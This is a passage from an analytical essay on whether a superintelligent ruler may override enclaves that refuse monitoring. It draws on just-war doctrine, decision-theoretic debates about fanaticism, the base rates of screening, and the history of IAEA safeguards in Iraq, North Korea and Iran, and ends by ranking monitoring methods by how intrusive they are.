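The law and ethics of war distinguish pre-emption, which is force against an attack that is about to happen, from prevention, which is force against a danger that might develop later. The usual test for pre-emption comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada into New York State, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that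 Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A missile that a colony was fuelling for launch would probably meet Webster's test, but a laboratory that might one day make a pathogen would not. Waiting until somebody was about to release the pathogen would probably be too late, so the ruler could instead ask when it would have its last chance to act. If someone can make the pathogen in a building that looks like a clinic, that chance may come before anybody there has thought of doing harm.

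The United Nations Charter is stricter than Webster and permits self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, explains that this may once have seemed reasonable because war is usually disastrous for all concerned, and because a state that waited for the first attack could often still defend itself. The second reason does not apply when the first attack uses an incurable disease.

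McMahan, quoted in Mises Review, also describes a moral objection to prevention. In traditional just war theory, a person becomes liable to attack only by actively posing a threat to others. Soldiers who have neither attacked nor prepared to attack are innocent, so a preventive war has no legitimate targets. McMahan's *Tanner Lecture Commentary* (2007) makes a similar point that punishing someone who has not yet done wrong is unjust, even if it would prevent a crime.

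In a colony where someone might misuse a laboratory, almost everybody is innocent in this sense. That is a very strong objection to bombing the colony, but a much weaker one to putting a sensor in the laboratory, because a sensor kills nobody. Innocent people already put up with searches at airports. But the colonists might lock the door, and the ruler would then have to give up or break in. Even a mild override depends on a threat of force, so the ruler should decide in advance how much force installing a sensor would justify.

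In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban took a more permissive view of prevention. He defended the ban on striking first mainly because a general licence for preventive war would make wars too frequent, but he allowed an exception for serious threats from rogue states. Shue (2005) read the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy and asked whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous. The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites raised that question again.

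Luban's worry about frequent wars applies less under a ruler, because only the ruler could use the licence. But the licence would also affect how enclaves behave. If the ruler attacked any community with a suspicious laboratory, communities with harmless laboratories would have a reason to hide them, which would give the ruler more grounds for suspicion. In *Consequentialism for beginners*, John Q (2004) replied to the judge Richard Posner's numerical case for pre-emptive war by asking whether to evaluate a single act or a general rule. A ruler that deals with enclaves for centuries in effect sets a rule, because each enclave can see what happened to the others.

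A more recent doctrine is closer to Bostrom's comparison with a failed state. Some governments hold that a state may use force against an armed group on another state's territory if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States relied on this doctrine in 2014 to justify its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Other states dispute it, partly because the attacker decides who counts as unwilling. The doctrine would suit an enclave with decent leaders and one plotter. The ruler would tell the leaders, give them time to arrest him and, if they failed, act against him alone. But the doctrine requires an actual armed group, whereas Bostrom's delinquent state may contain no plotters and is at fault only for refusing to check.

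### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose that the ruler ignored questions of guilt and simply compared expected harms. It would override an enclave whenever

p × L > C

The risk would justify override if pL > C, where p is the amount by which override lowers the chance of a catastrophe, L is the number of lives that would be lost in the catastrophe, and C is the harm done by override, also measured in lives. If L is the eight billion people alive today and override would kill one person, p only has to exceed one in eight billion.

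Some people would also count the future lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom has estimated that a future civilization might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, which Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives as an example of where such reasoning leads. If L is 10^52, the ruler ought to kill all 500 inhabitants of a farming village whenever this would lower the chance of extinction by more than 5 × 10^-50. No evidence about the village could rule out a chance that small. The same arithmetic could forbid the killing, since the villagers might have a 10^-49 chance of saving humanity one day. Nobody can estimate such probabilities, so the decision would depend on which possibilities the ruler happened to consider.

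Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, and some of them defend it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that for any sure gain and any tiny probability, some prize is so large that having that chance of winning it is better than the sure gain. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his intuition but thinks denying it is worse.

One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a chain of trades. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of winning if the prize became vastly bigger. Suppose that each trade reduces the chance to 99% of what it was and makes the prize a thousand times larger. After about 2,060 trades, a certainty has become a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must refuse one of the small trades, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Wilkinson also argues that people who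 reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. A ruler that rejected fanaticism might therefore have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do about a village in Oregon.

Opponents have suggested ignoring very small probabilities or capping how much any outcome can count. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney turns to stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. In this simple case, neither option dominates, because killing the villagers makes it slightly more likely that humanity survives, while sparing them makes it far more likely that humanity survives with the village intact. A theory that required only dominance would therefore allow the ruler to spare them. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell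 (2021) examines another of Wilkinson's arguments and a related one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, and finds both instructive but unpersuasive.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would not help the ruler much, for a reason given in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023). Real choices about catastrophes rarely involve a tiny probability by itself, because humanity already faces some risk from other causes. If that risk is 1 per cent a century and an enclave raises it to 1.0000001 per cent, only the difference is small enough to ignore. Tarsney shows that a general rule against making sacrifices to avoid such small increases in risk conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences should not be circular. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold a middle view, on which reason requires neither the fanatical choice nor its opposite.

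The middle view is probably the best one for the ruler. It could rationally leave the village alone and defer to the villagers' refusal where the arithmetic is inconclusive. But this does not protect the high-technology enclave. The earlier guesses, which assumed that 100 people there could end civilization, put its risk over a century at about 0.1 per cent, an expected loss of eight million lives among people alive today. The ruler need not be fanatical to worry about a loss of that size. The guesses may be far too high, but showing that would take evidence about germs and laboratories, not decision theory alone.

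### A thousand innocent suspects

Even if the danger is large enough to act on, the ruler still has to find the dangerous people. Suppose that 100 enclaves have five million residents between them, five of whom are plotters. If the ruler screens everyone with a method that catches all five but also flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it will have about 5,000 innocent suspects. The chance that any one suspect is a plotter is then only about 0.1 per cent.

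Bostrom thinks that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb and a few great cities already lay in ruins, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who, by some unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. The two standards are almost the same. The screening in this example falls short of both by a factor of ten, so the ruler would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent to meet them.

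Bostrom predicts what frightened people would support but does not recommend it. Their support would not show that the policy was fair, particularly if they lived outside the enclaves and the prisoners came from inside. They also might not understand the error rate. In a study that Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

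If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, it would clear all but about five of the 5,000 innocent suspects, leaving one innocent person for each plotter. But the errors would probably not be independent. For example, a woman who keeps bacteria in her cellar to make cheese would look suspicious both times. Screening everyone each year would also put more innocent people under suspicion. If the errors were independent from year to year, about 50,000 innocent people would become suspects at least once in a decade.

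The ruler could also take much milder measures against suspects than imprisonment. In his notes, Bostrom suggests barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need, or requiring only people on a list to wear a device with cameras and microphones. Imprisoning 5,000 innocent people is far more serious than stopping them from buying a machine that makes DNA.

All this assumes that the ruler can observe individuals. If it could only watch from outside, it might at best learn which enclaves contain a plotter. If the five plotters lived in five different enclaves and the ruler acted against all five enclaves, it would override the refusals of 250,000 people, or about 50,000 for every plotter. An enclave that keeps out every observer may expose its innocent members to more force, because the ruler cannot tell them from the plotters.

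### A judge in its own case

The ruler also decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it has an interest in the answer. A plague would kill people but leave the ruler as powerful as before, while some enclaves would threaten its supremacy without endangering anyone. A colony that built a friendly superintelligence and used it only to defend itself would end the ruler's supremacy. Another enclave might only broadcast criticism of the ruler, but criticism so good that half the world stopped supporting it.

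Only the plague gives outsiders a complaint under the first premise. The ruler could reply that people are safe only while it rules, so every threat to its rule is a threat to them. It might be right about some rival AIs. But human governments have often said the same about newspapers and opposition parties, and this argument would justify suppressing any enclave that became strong or popular. The ruler should therefore have to show how people would be harmed, not just that its own power would shrink.

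John Locke explained the danger of such judges in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Without a government, he argued, people would judge their own disputes, and self-love would make them favor themselves and their friends. Government is the remedy, but Locke denied that an absolute monarch could provide it, because "absolute monarchs are but men" and a subject whom the monarch wrongs has nobody to appeal to. He compared people who accept such a ruler to people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

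Locke's objection still partly applies to a benevolent superintelligence. It is not a man and perhaps has no self-love, but the colonists still have nobody to appeal to and can't check that it is as impartial as it claims. A ruler with slightly bad values would give the same reasons as a good one for inspecting their laboratory.

Locke also held that people who do not join a political society stay in the state of nature, where they keep their freedom but everyone may use force in self-defence. A person may kill someone who has a settled plan to kill him. The ruler's citizens could therefore defend themselves against a plotter in the colony, and the ruler could act for them. But this right would not make the ruler the colony's lawful judge or give it authority over colonists who had done nothing.

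The ruler could let a panel of citizens decide whether the risk justifies overriding a refusal. In a note on surveillance, Bostrom imagines sending suspicious footage, without names, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them thought it deserved further investigation. For an exempt colony, half of the panel could come from other enclaves, and the ruler could require a majority before it used force. Nobody could make the ruler obey the panel, but its citizens would know when it had disobeyed, and this would hurt a ruler that depended on their support.

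### What outsiders lose by closing an enclave

Enclaves could also make outsiders safer, which the argument for override leaves out. Sandberg worried in 2001 that a Sysop searching for threats might come across a new one that wiped everyone out, because people had not had the "dispersal and freedom" that might have saved some of them. He preferred a society that keeps growing and changing, in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. Atkins answered that a Sysop could change its mind if the arrangement failed or if it found a better one. He also said he would not like even a small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people, and he regarded leaving things to chance as gambling. But a Sysop can correct a failure only if it survives and its judgement is still sound enough to recognise the problem.

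Bostrom worried early on that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it, and he later warned that world government could create a "single point of failure". A government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. An enclave is already such an experiment. If people were happier or more inventive there, everyone else could see it. This benefit requires contact, so a ruler that sealed off an enclave for safety would lose much of it.

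A rough calculation shows when the protection is worth the danger. Suppose that the ruler has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously in a century, and that each enclave independently has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the failure and putting things right. Suppose also that each enclave has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster. The first enclave then removes 0.2 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1. The fourth removes slightly more risk than it adds, but the fifth removes less. A hundred enclaves could remove at most the original 1 percentage point, but they would add nearly 10. These numbers are guesses, but with most other values the first few enclaves would still provide most of the protection, while each new one would add about the same danger.

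The calculation also treats the two disasters as equally bad and assumes that a surviving enclave could repair the damage. An enclave that could save only itself would preserve 50,000 people out of eight billion. That is a small benefit to anyone who cares only about people alive now, but a very large one to someone who cares mainly about the 10^52 lives that might follow, since a small group could start again. The huge number of possible future lives, which seemed to justify any intrusion into an enclave, can therefore also justify protecting it.

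Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines a similar trade-off in estimating how many people should share power over the future after AI becomes extremely capable. A larger number makes it more likely that someone has the right values and is determined to act on them, and that people with power hear from equals who disagree with them. But it also makes it more likely that the group includes a "destroyer", someone who wants to ruin much of what others value. Without destroyers, the main benefits keep growing until about a million people share power, then level off. If between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, a range the article calls a wild guess, the best number falls to about 10,000. The article also considers it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much harm alone, because others could demand verifiable promises before letting that person leave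 the solar system. It therefore gives destroyers less weight, and its models put the overall best number between about 10,000 and a million.

These figures are about people with a real share of power, and most enclaves would have almost none. Forethought's model also assumes that people differ from one another as much as two humans picked at random, and fifty thousand colonists who left for the same reason would be more alike than that. Still, the article estimates that most of the gain from hearing disagreement comes from increasing the number of people who hold power from one to between ten and a hundred. A world with a single ruler is at the bottom of that range, so even a few independent communities might improve the ruler's judgement considerably, provided the ruler listened to them.

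### The village and the colony

In the low-technology enclave, the argument for override fails at its third premise, and probably at its second. The villagers could build a nuclear weapon with their tools, but they would need a uranium enrichment plant large enough for the ruler to see from outside. They could perhaps make nerve gas in a barn, as Aum Shinrikyo did in its own buildings. That risk would justify protecting the nearest town and arresting anyone who tried, but the gas would not endanger the world. Only someone who based the decision on minute probabilities would put sensors in every barn to prevent it.

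The village also takes few resources to keep, and it would be a safeguard if the ruler stopped working. The farmers would still know how to feed themselves, when billions of people who had relied on machines might not. But the farmers would be helpless against a ruler that turned hostile.

The colony could do more in that situation because it would have its own scientists and computers, but the argument for overriding its refusal is also strongest there. If its laboratories could make a pathogen that no defence would stop, the second and third premises would both hold, and the ruler could not wait until an attack was imminent. That would justify controls on those laboratories, but not killing or imprisoning colonists who had done nothing, or searching the whole colony for anything that might weaken the ruler.

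The ruler should also try controls that don't require inspectors to enter the colony. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. The colony could buy its DNA from them and give up its own machines, which would remove part of the reason to inspect its laboratories. The ruler would still have to confirm that the machines were gone.

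## What nuclear inspection shows about monitoring the unwilling

To confirm that a colony has given up its DNA machines, inspectors have to look for any it has kept. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for more than sixty years, and their record is the most detailed of any attempt to monitor reluctant communities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the United Nations system, runs checks called safeguards to verify that countries are not secretly turning civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. Most countries accept safeguards as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and recognises only five states as nuclear powers. A few countries have stayed outside the treaty, and others have joined and cheated.

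### What inspectors may see

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but each accepts safeguards on part of its nuclear industry. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls this an item-specific agreement because it covers only listed items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. Inspectors may check the items the country declares, but they have no right to enter a weapons laboratory nearby. For 2024 the agency concluded that the safeguarded items in all three countries had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly has them, so the conclusion is very little help in judging how dangerous the three countries are. A colony could make a similar offer, letting the ruler inspect a DNA machine it had bought without mentioning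 the ones it had built.

A treaty member without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and the design of the plants that hold it. Inspectors visit those plants to count and measure the material and to check seals and cameras. The agreement legally covers undeclared material as well, but inspectors normally visit only declared places, so they can establish that the declared material is still there but not that the country has no other material. In 2024 the agency could conclude only this much about 31 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no broader one, according to Energy Jobline (2025).

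Many small countries have hardly any nuclear material, and the agency offers them a small quantities protocol that suspends much of the comprehensive agreement. Under the original version, published in 1974, a country qualified if it had no nuclear material in a plant and less than certain amounts elsewhere, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The country reported its nuclear imports and exports each year, but it gave no starting inventory and did not have to admit inspectors. The agency therefore relied on the country's own claim that it had too little material to need inspection.

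In 2005 the agency's governing board recognised this as a weakness. The revised protocol requires an initial inventory, early notice of any new plant, and access for inspectors. A country that decides to build a plant no longer qualifies. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2024 the agency drew no conclusion about 15 countries that still had the original version. The low-technology enclave is an obvious candidate for a small quantities protocol. A ruler that copied the original version would leave the enclave alone for as long as it claimed to be low-technology. Under the revised version, the enclave would also have to declare what it had at the start, report any important change, and admit inspectors.

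The broadest grade of access adds an Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in 1997. Under it, a country also declares its uranium mines, the factories that make equipment such as centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at a day's notice and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. If they find no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. This conclusion rests only on finding nothing suspicious, and the agency acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance.

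A country that opens itself this widely may receive fewer routine inspections. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can reduce its checks at some plants, because it no longer has to assume that a hidden workshop exists to use material diverted from them. Under similar rules, a colony that let inspectors ask to see any building could have fewer visits than one that confined them to a single laboratory.

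The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards, but all have volunteered some civilian plants or material for inspection. They did so partly to answer the worry that inspections put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage. A ruler could open some of its own laboratories to the colonists for the same reason. The colonists would learn little about its other laboratories, but they might resent inspection less.

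### Inspecting in time

Inspectors need to visit more often when the material could be turned into a weapon more quickly. The IAEA estimates the conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It also estimates the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

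| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As for the metals | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either, in fuel that has been in a reactor | As for the metals | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
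| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

Suppose that a country begins to divert material just after an inspection. Let I be the interval between inspections, A the time needed to analyse the findings, R the time needed to act on them, and T the conversion time. The inspectors are in time only if

I + A + R < T

If spent reactor fuel has a conversion time of 90 days, analysis takes two weeks and a response takes a month, inspections can be at most 46 days apart. If plutonium metal has a conversion time of ten days, those delays are too long however often inspectors visit. Inspectors would need permanent cameras or staff living on the site, and somebody ready to act at once. Monitoring generally has to be more intrusive when the conversion time is shorter.

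The agency's own rule is laxer. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it may be longer in a country where the agency has found no undeclared material or activities. This leaves no time for a response. However, the conversion times are cautious estimates, because they assume that every necessary workshop already exists and works, that the other parts of the bomb are ready, and that transport and final assembly take no time.

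A ruler could meet the stricter condition with fewer visits than human inspectors need. If it took one day to analyse and respond, it could leave almost 89 days between inspections of the same spent fuel. But this advantage disappears when the conversion time is very short, so no practical schedule of visits would catch a laboratory that could make a pathogen overnight in time to respond.

Inspectors also have to measure accurately. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it only to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error. Somebody could remove it a little at a time.

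Countries can ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards, but they must give up the exemption before they process or store that material with safeguarded material. Eight countries that each kept an exempt kilogram of plutonium would still have a significant quantity between them. A ruler that set a separate limit for each enclave would likewise have to watch for enclaves pooling what they had.

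Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency plans inspections by mapping the ways a country could obtain material for one bomb, without judging whether it wants one. A ruler that did the same would not have to screen colonists for murderous intentions, and such screening could make suspects of thousands of innocent people. But the ruler would have to inspect peaceful colonists too if they had dangerous equipment.

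### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not routinely enter. Inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them far wider access.

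Iraq also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a bomb within months, but war interrupted the attempt. Inspectors visited twice a year, six months apart, while the agency estimated that such material in used fuel could be converted into bomb components in one to three months. More frequent visits would have made this plan riskier for Iraq, but they would not have led inspectors to the secret enrichment sites.

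The discovery changed the rules for everyone. Until 1992, a country had to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, but now it has to do so as soon as it decides to build. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Additional Protocol. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* also attributes the change to South Africa's disclosure that it had built and dismantled a secret arsenal, and to North Korea's inaccurate declarations. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) write that the reforms after 1991 changed the philosophy of verification and made safeguards much more effective.

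As with nuclear inspection, a ruler that inspected only the laboratories an enclave had declared would be checking the places where a plotter was least likely to work. The nuclear remedy, wider access for inspectors, however, also affected countries that had never cheated. If one enclave hid a laboratory and the ruler then demanded wider access everywhere, the other enclaves would lose privacy because of that enclave's violation.

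### North Korea outside the treaty

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and the following month it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that only one day of its notice period remained.

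The treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw, which is as long as the agency's highest estimate for turning spent fuel into bomb parts. North Korea had about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage. A country can therefore use the benefits of membership to acquire dangerous material and then leave with it. A ruler that let an enclave cancel its inspection agreement would need either a notice period longer than the conversion time or a rule that the enclave hand over its dangerous equipment first.

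North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It has never signed the treaty banning such tests, but the worldwide monitoring network built for that treaty detected all six with seismometers. The network also has instruments that detect radioactive gas, and about two weeks after the first test a station in northern Canada found xenon consistent with it. The network needed no access to North Korea because shock waves and wind crossed the border. But it found no radioactive gas after the 2009 test, and seismometers alone can show that there was an explosion without proving that it was nuclear.

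Seismic monitoring of North Korea's nuclear tests is the most successful example of monitoring a non-member from outside, but it detected the weapon only after North Korea had built one, and it could not count the bombs that North Korea never exploded. An enclave developing a pathogen might not need a test at all, and if it held one, the test would not cause tremors that stations as far away as Canada could detect.

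However, detection was not the main problem, because the first suspicious samples came about fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear explosion. Japanese police had far less warning about Aum Shinrikyo. Other governments negotiated, offered aid and imposed sanctions, but did not stop the programme. A powerful ruler could have acted on the same evidence. The agency still needs an invitation to return to North Korea, and *IAEA's Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to do so "if and when requested" among the agency's goals.

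### Iran after the bombing

Inspectors were losing access in Iran before other countries attacked its nuclear sites. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

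The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes in detail how such preventive force affected inspection. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and soon decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, and in November the head of the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The next day the agency's board asked for information on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the September agreement terminated. American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again.

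Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in early June 2026. Later that month, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's head expected inspections to go ahead, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran gave no access to any nuclear facility in the following reporting period, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China could veto any measure.

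Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported. The dispute was still unresolved on 29 November 2026, when Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

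The agency no longer knows where Iran's most dangerous uranium is. It estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The uranium was a pure compound, which has a conversion time of one to three weeks. By the end of November 2026, about 76 weeks had passed since the attacks began, so the inspectors had been absent for at least 25 times as long as the timeliness rule would allow. Iran might not have been able to build ten bombs in that time, because the conversion time assumes working facilities and the attacks destroyed or badly damaged its three enrichment plants.

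The agency has tried to follow events from outside using commercial satellite images. They showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what was in the tunnels. The agency also knows that there is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but not exactly where. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but the bombing began before they could go.

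It is difficult to judge how much safer the strikes made anyone. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that inspectors had identified no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. The strikes therefore probably set the enrichment programme back considerably. They also made it much harder to learn what remained, although inspectors' access was already poor and Iran might have restricted it further anyway. Libnanews points out that the agency's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran diverted anything. A ruler that bombed a colony's known laboratories might likewise reduce the danger but know less about what remained.

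Iran's stated objections are also relevant to how an enclave might respond to inspection. The deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. Eslami said Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack. Both men had reasons to excuse secrecy, but a country that expects an attack does have a reason to hide its facilities from anyone who might help the attacker.

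Confidentiality rules offer limited protection against this. Safeguards rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) bar the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person, but one exception lets it give its board specific information when necessary. The United States has a seat on that board. Inspectors who used cryptographic methods to check a warhead without learning its design would still know which building it was in.

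### Why software is harder to inspect

Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that removing plutonium from a store leaves less plutonium there. But a colonist who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors could examine it before and after the theft and find nothing missing. Software has no equivalent of the eight-kilogram threshold for plutonium either, because one copy may be enough. Some software also has almost no conversion time. A model that writes useful programs can start looking for weaknesses in other people's computers as soon as somebody gives it a different instruction.

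Computer chips are more like uranium. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors can count them. But enriching uranium to weapons grade may leave traces in a plant that inspectors can find with a swab, whereas a chip looks the same after training a rival AI. Pathogens are also hard to monitor, because somebody could steal a few cells from a vial and the remaining cells could multiply to replace them before the next inspection.

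The inspectors are also a poor model for the ruler. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, or just over two per site. A superintelligence could watch every room in a colony continuously, analyse what it saw at once, and intervene without asking the Security Council. It could avoid many of the failures in Iraq and North Korea, but it would have more trouble overcoming suspicion like Iran's. Iran suspects that IAEA inspections help countries that have bombers, even though the agency has none itself. Colonists would have more reason to be suspicious, because the same ruler would control both the inspectors and the weapons.

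## How little monitoring would be enough

Colonists who distrust inspectors have less to fear if the inspectors learn less, so a ruler that wants their cooperation should look for the least intrusive check that still gives enough warning of the threat in question. Bostrom writes that a state's ability to catch a destructive plot in time depends on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether they look different from activities that nobody wants to ban. All three factors make a uranium enrichment plant easy to detect, but they may make a small pathogen laboratory hard to detect.

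### From no monitoring to continuous presence

| Monitoring | What it detects | What else it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harm that has already reached outsiders | Nothing | Every threat until it strikes |
| Border monitoring | Large buildings, heat, launches, explosions, goods in transit | Trade, travel and harvests | Small laboratories, software, and chips already inside |
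| Control of inputs | Attempts to buy chips, synthetic DNA or the machines that make them | What the enclave buys | Whatever the enclave already has or can make itself |
| Sealed sensors | The answer to one fixed question | Very little, if the seal holds | Everything outside the question, and places with no sensor |
| Inspection on suspicion | Hidden rooms, equipment and traces of material | The contents of the searched building | Projects that arouse no suspicion or finish first |
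| Continuous presence | Preparations while they are under way | Most of daily life | Unspoken plans, and computation that a camera cannot read |

Border monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could wait at the gates of certain former missile factories, weigh any departing vehicle big enough to hold such a missile, and X-ray some of them. They could not enter the vehicles or the factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this example. The method suited missiles because they are too big to carry out by hand. It is less suited to a vial or a memory card, which fits in a pocket.

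Controlling inputs means monitoring suppliers instead of their customers. If a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, as Bostrom suggests, they can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, screens orders in encrypted form, so it can check them without learning what the customer is making or revealing the list. But a list only covers dangers that somebody has already recognised, and the method fails altogether if the colony can build its own machines for making DNA.

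A sealed sensor inside the enclave could report only the yes-or-no answer to one question, such as whether a particular machine has made any listed sequence. Although this is interior monitoring, it may reveal less than a satellite does. A sensor that reports once a day sends 365 bits a year, while a video camera running at a million bits a second sends more than that in a thousandth of a second. The number of bits is only a rough guide to privacy, however, because a single bit can also reveal whether a family prays.

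Sensors also give false alarms. If the colony has 100 sensors and each gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days, the ruler will receive about 37 a year. Somebody has to investigate these, so the sensors' error rate determines how often inspectors visit.

Scher and colleagues set out rules for inspecting a site on suspicion, which they call a challenge inspection. It requires credible information and the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The country concerned must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accused country and its accuser approve the inspectors, who may share only information that concerns the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The colony's false alarms would use up that allowance in less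 than seven months.

Some workplaces routinely have full-time inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are there. These inspectors and the workers they watch go home at night, whereas continuous monitoring of an enclave would mean watching people where they live.

The levels are only roughly in order. A sensor that is always on may reveal less than one thorough search of a house, and the ruler might learn more about the colony's politics from a complete record of its purchases than from either.

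### The High-tech Panopticon

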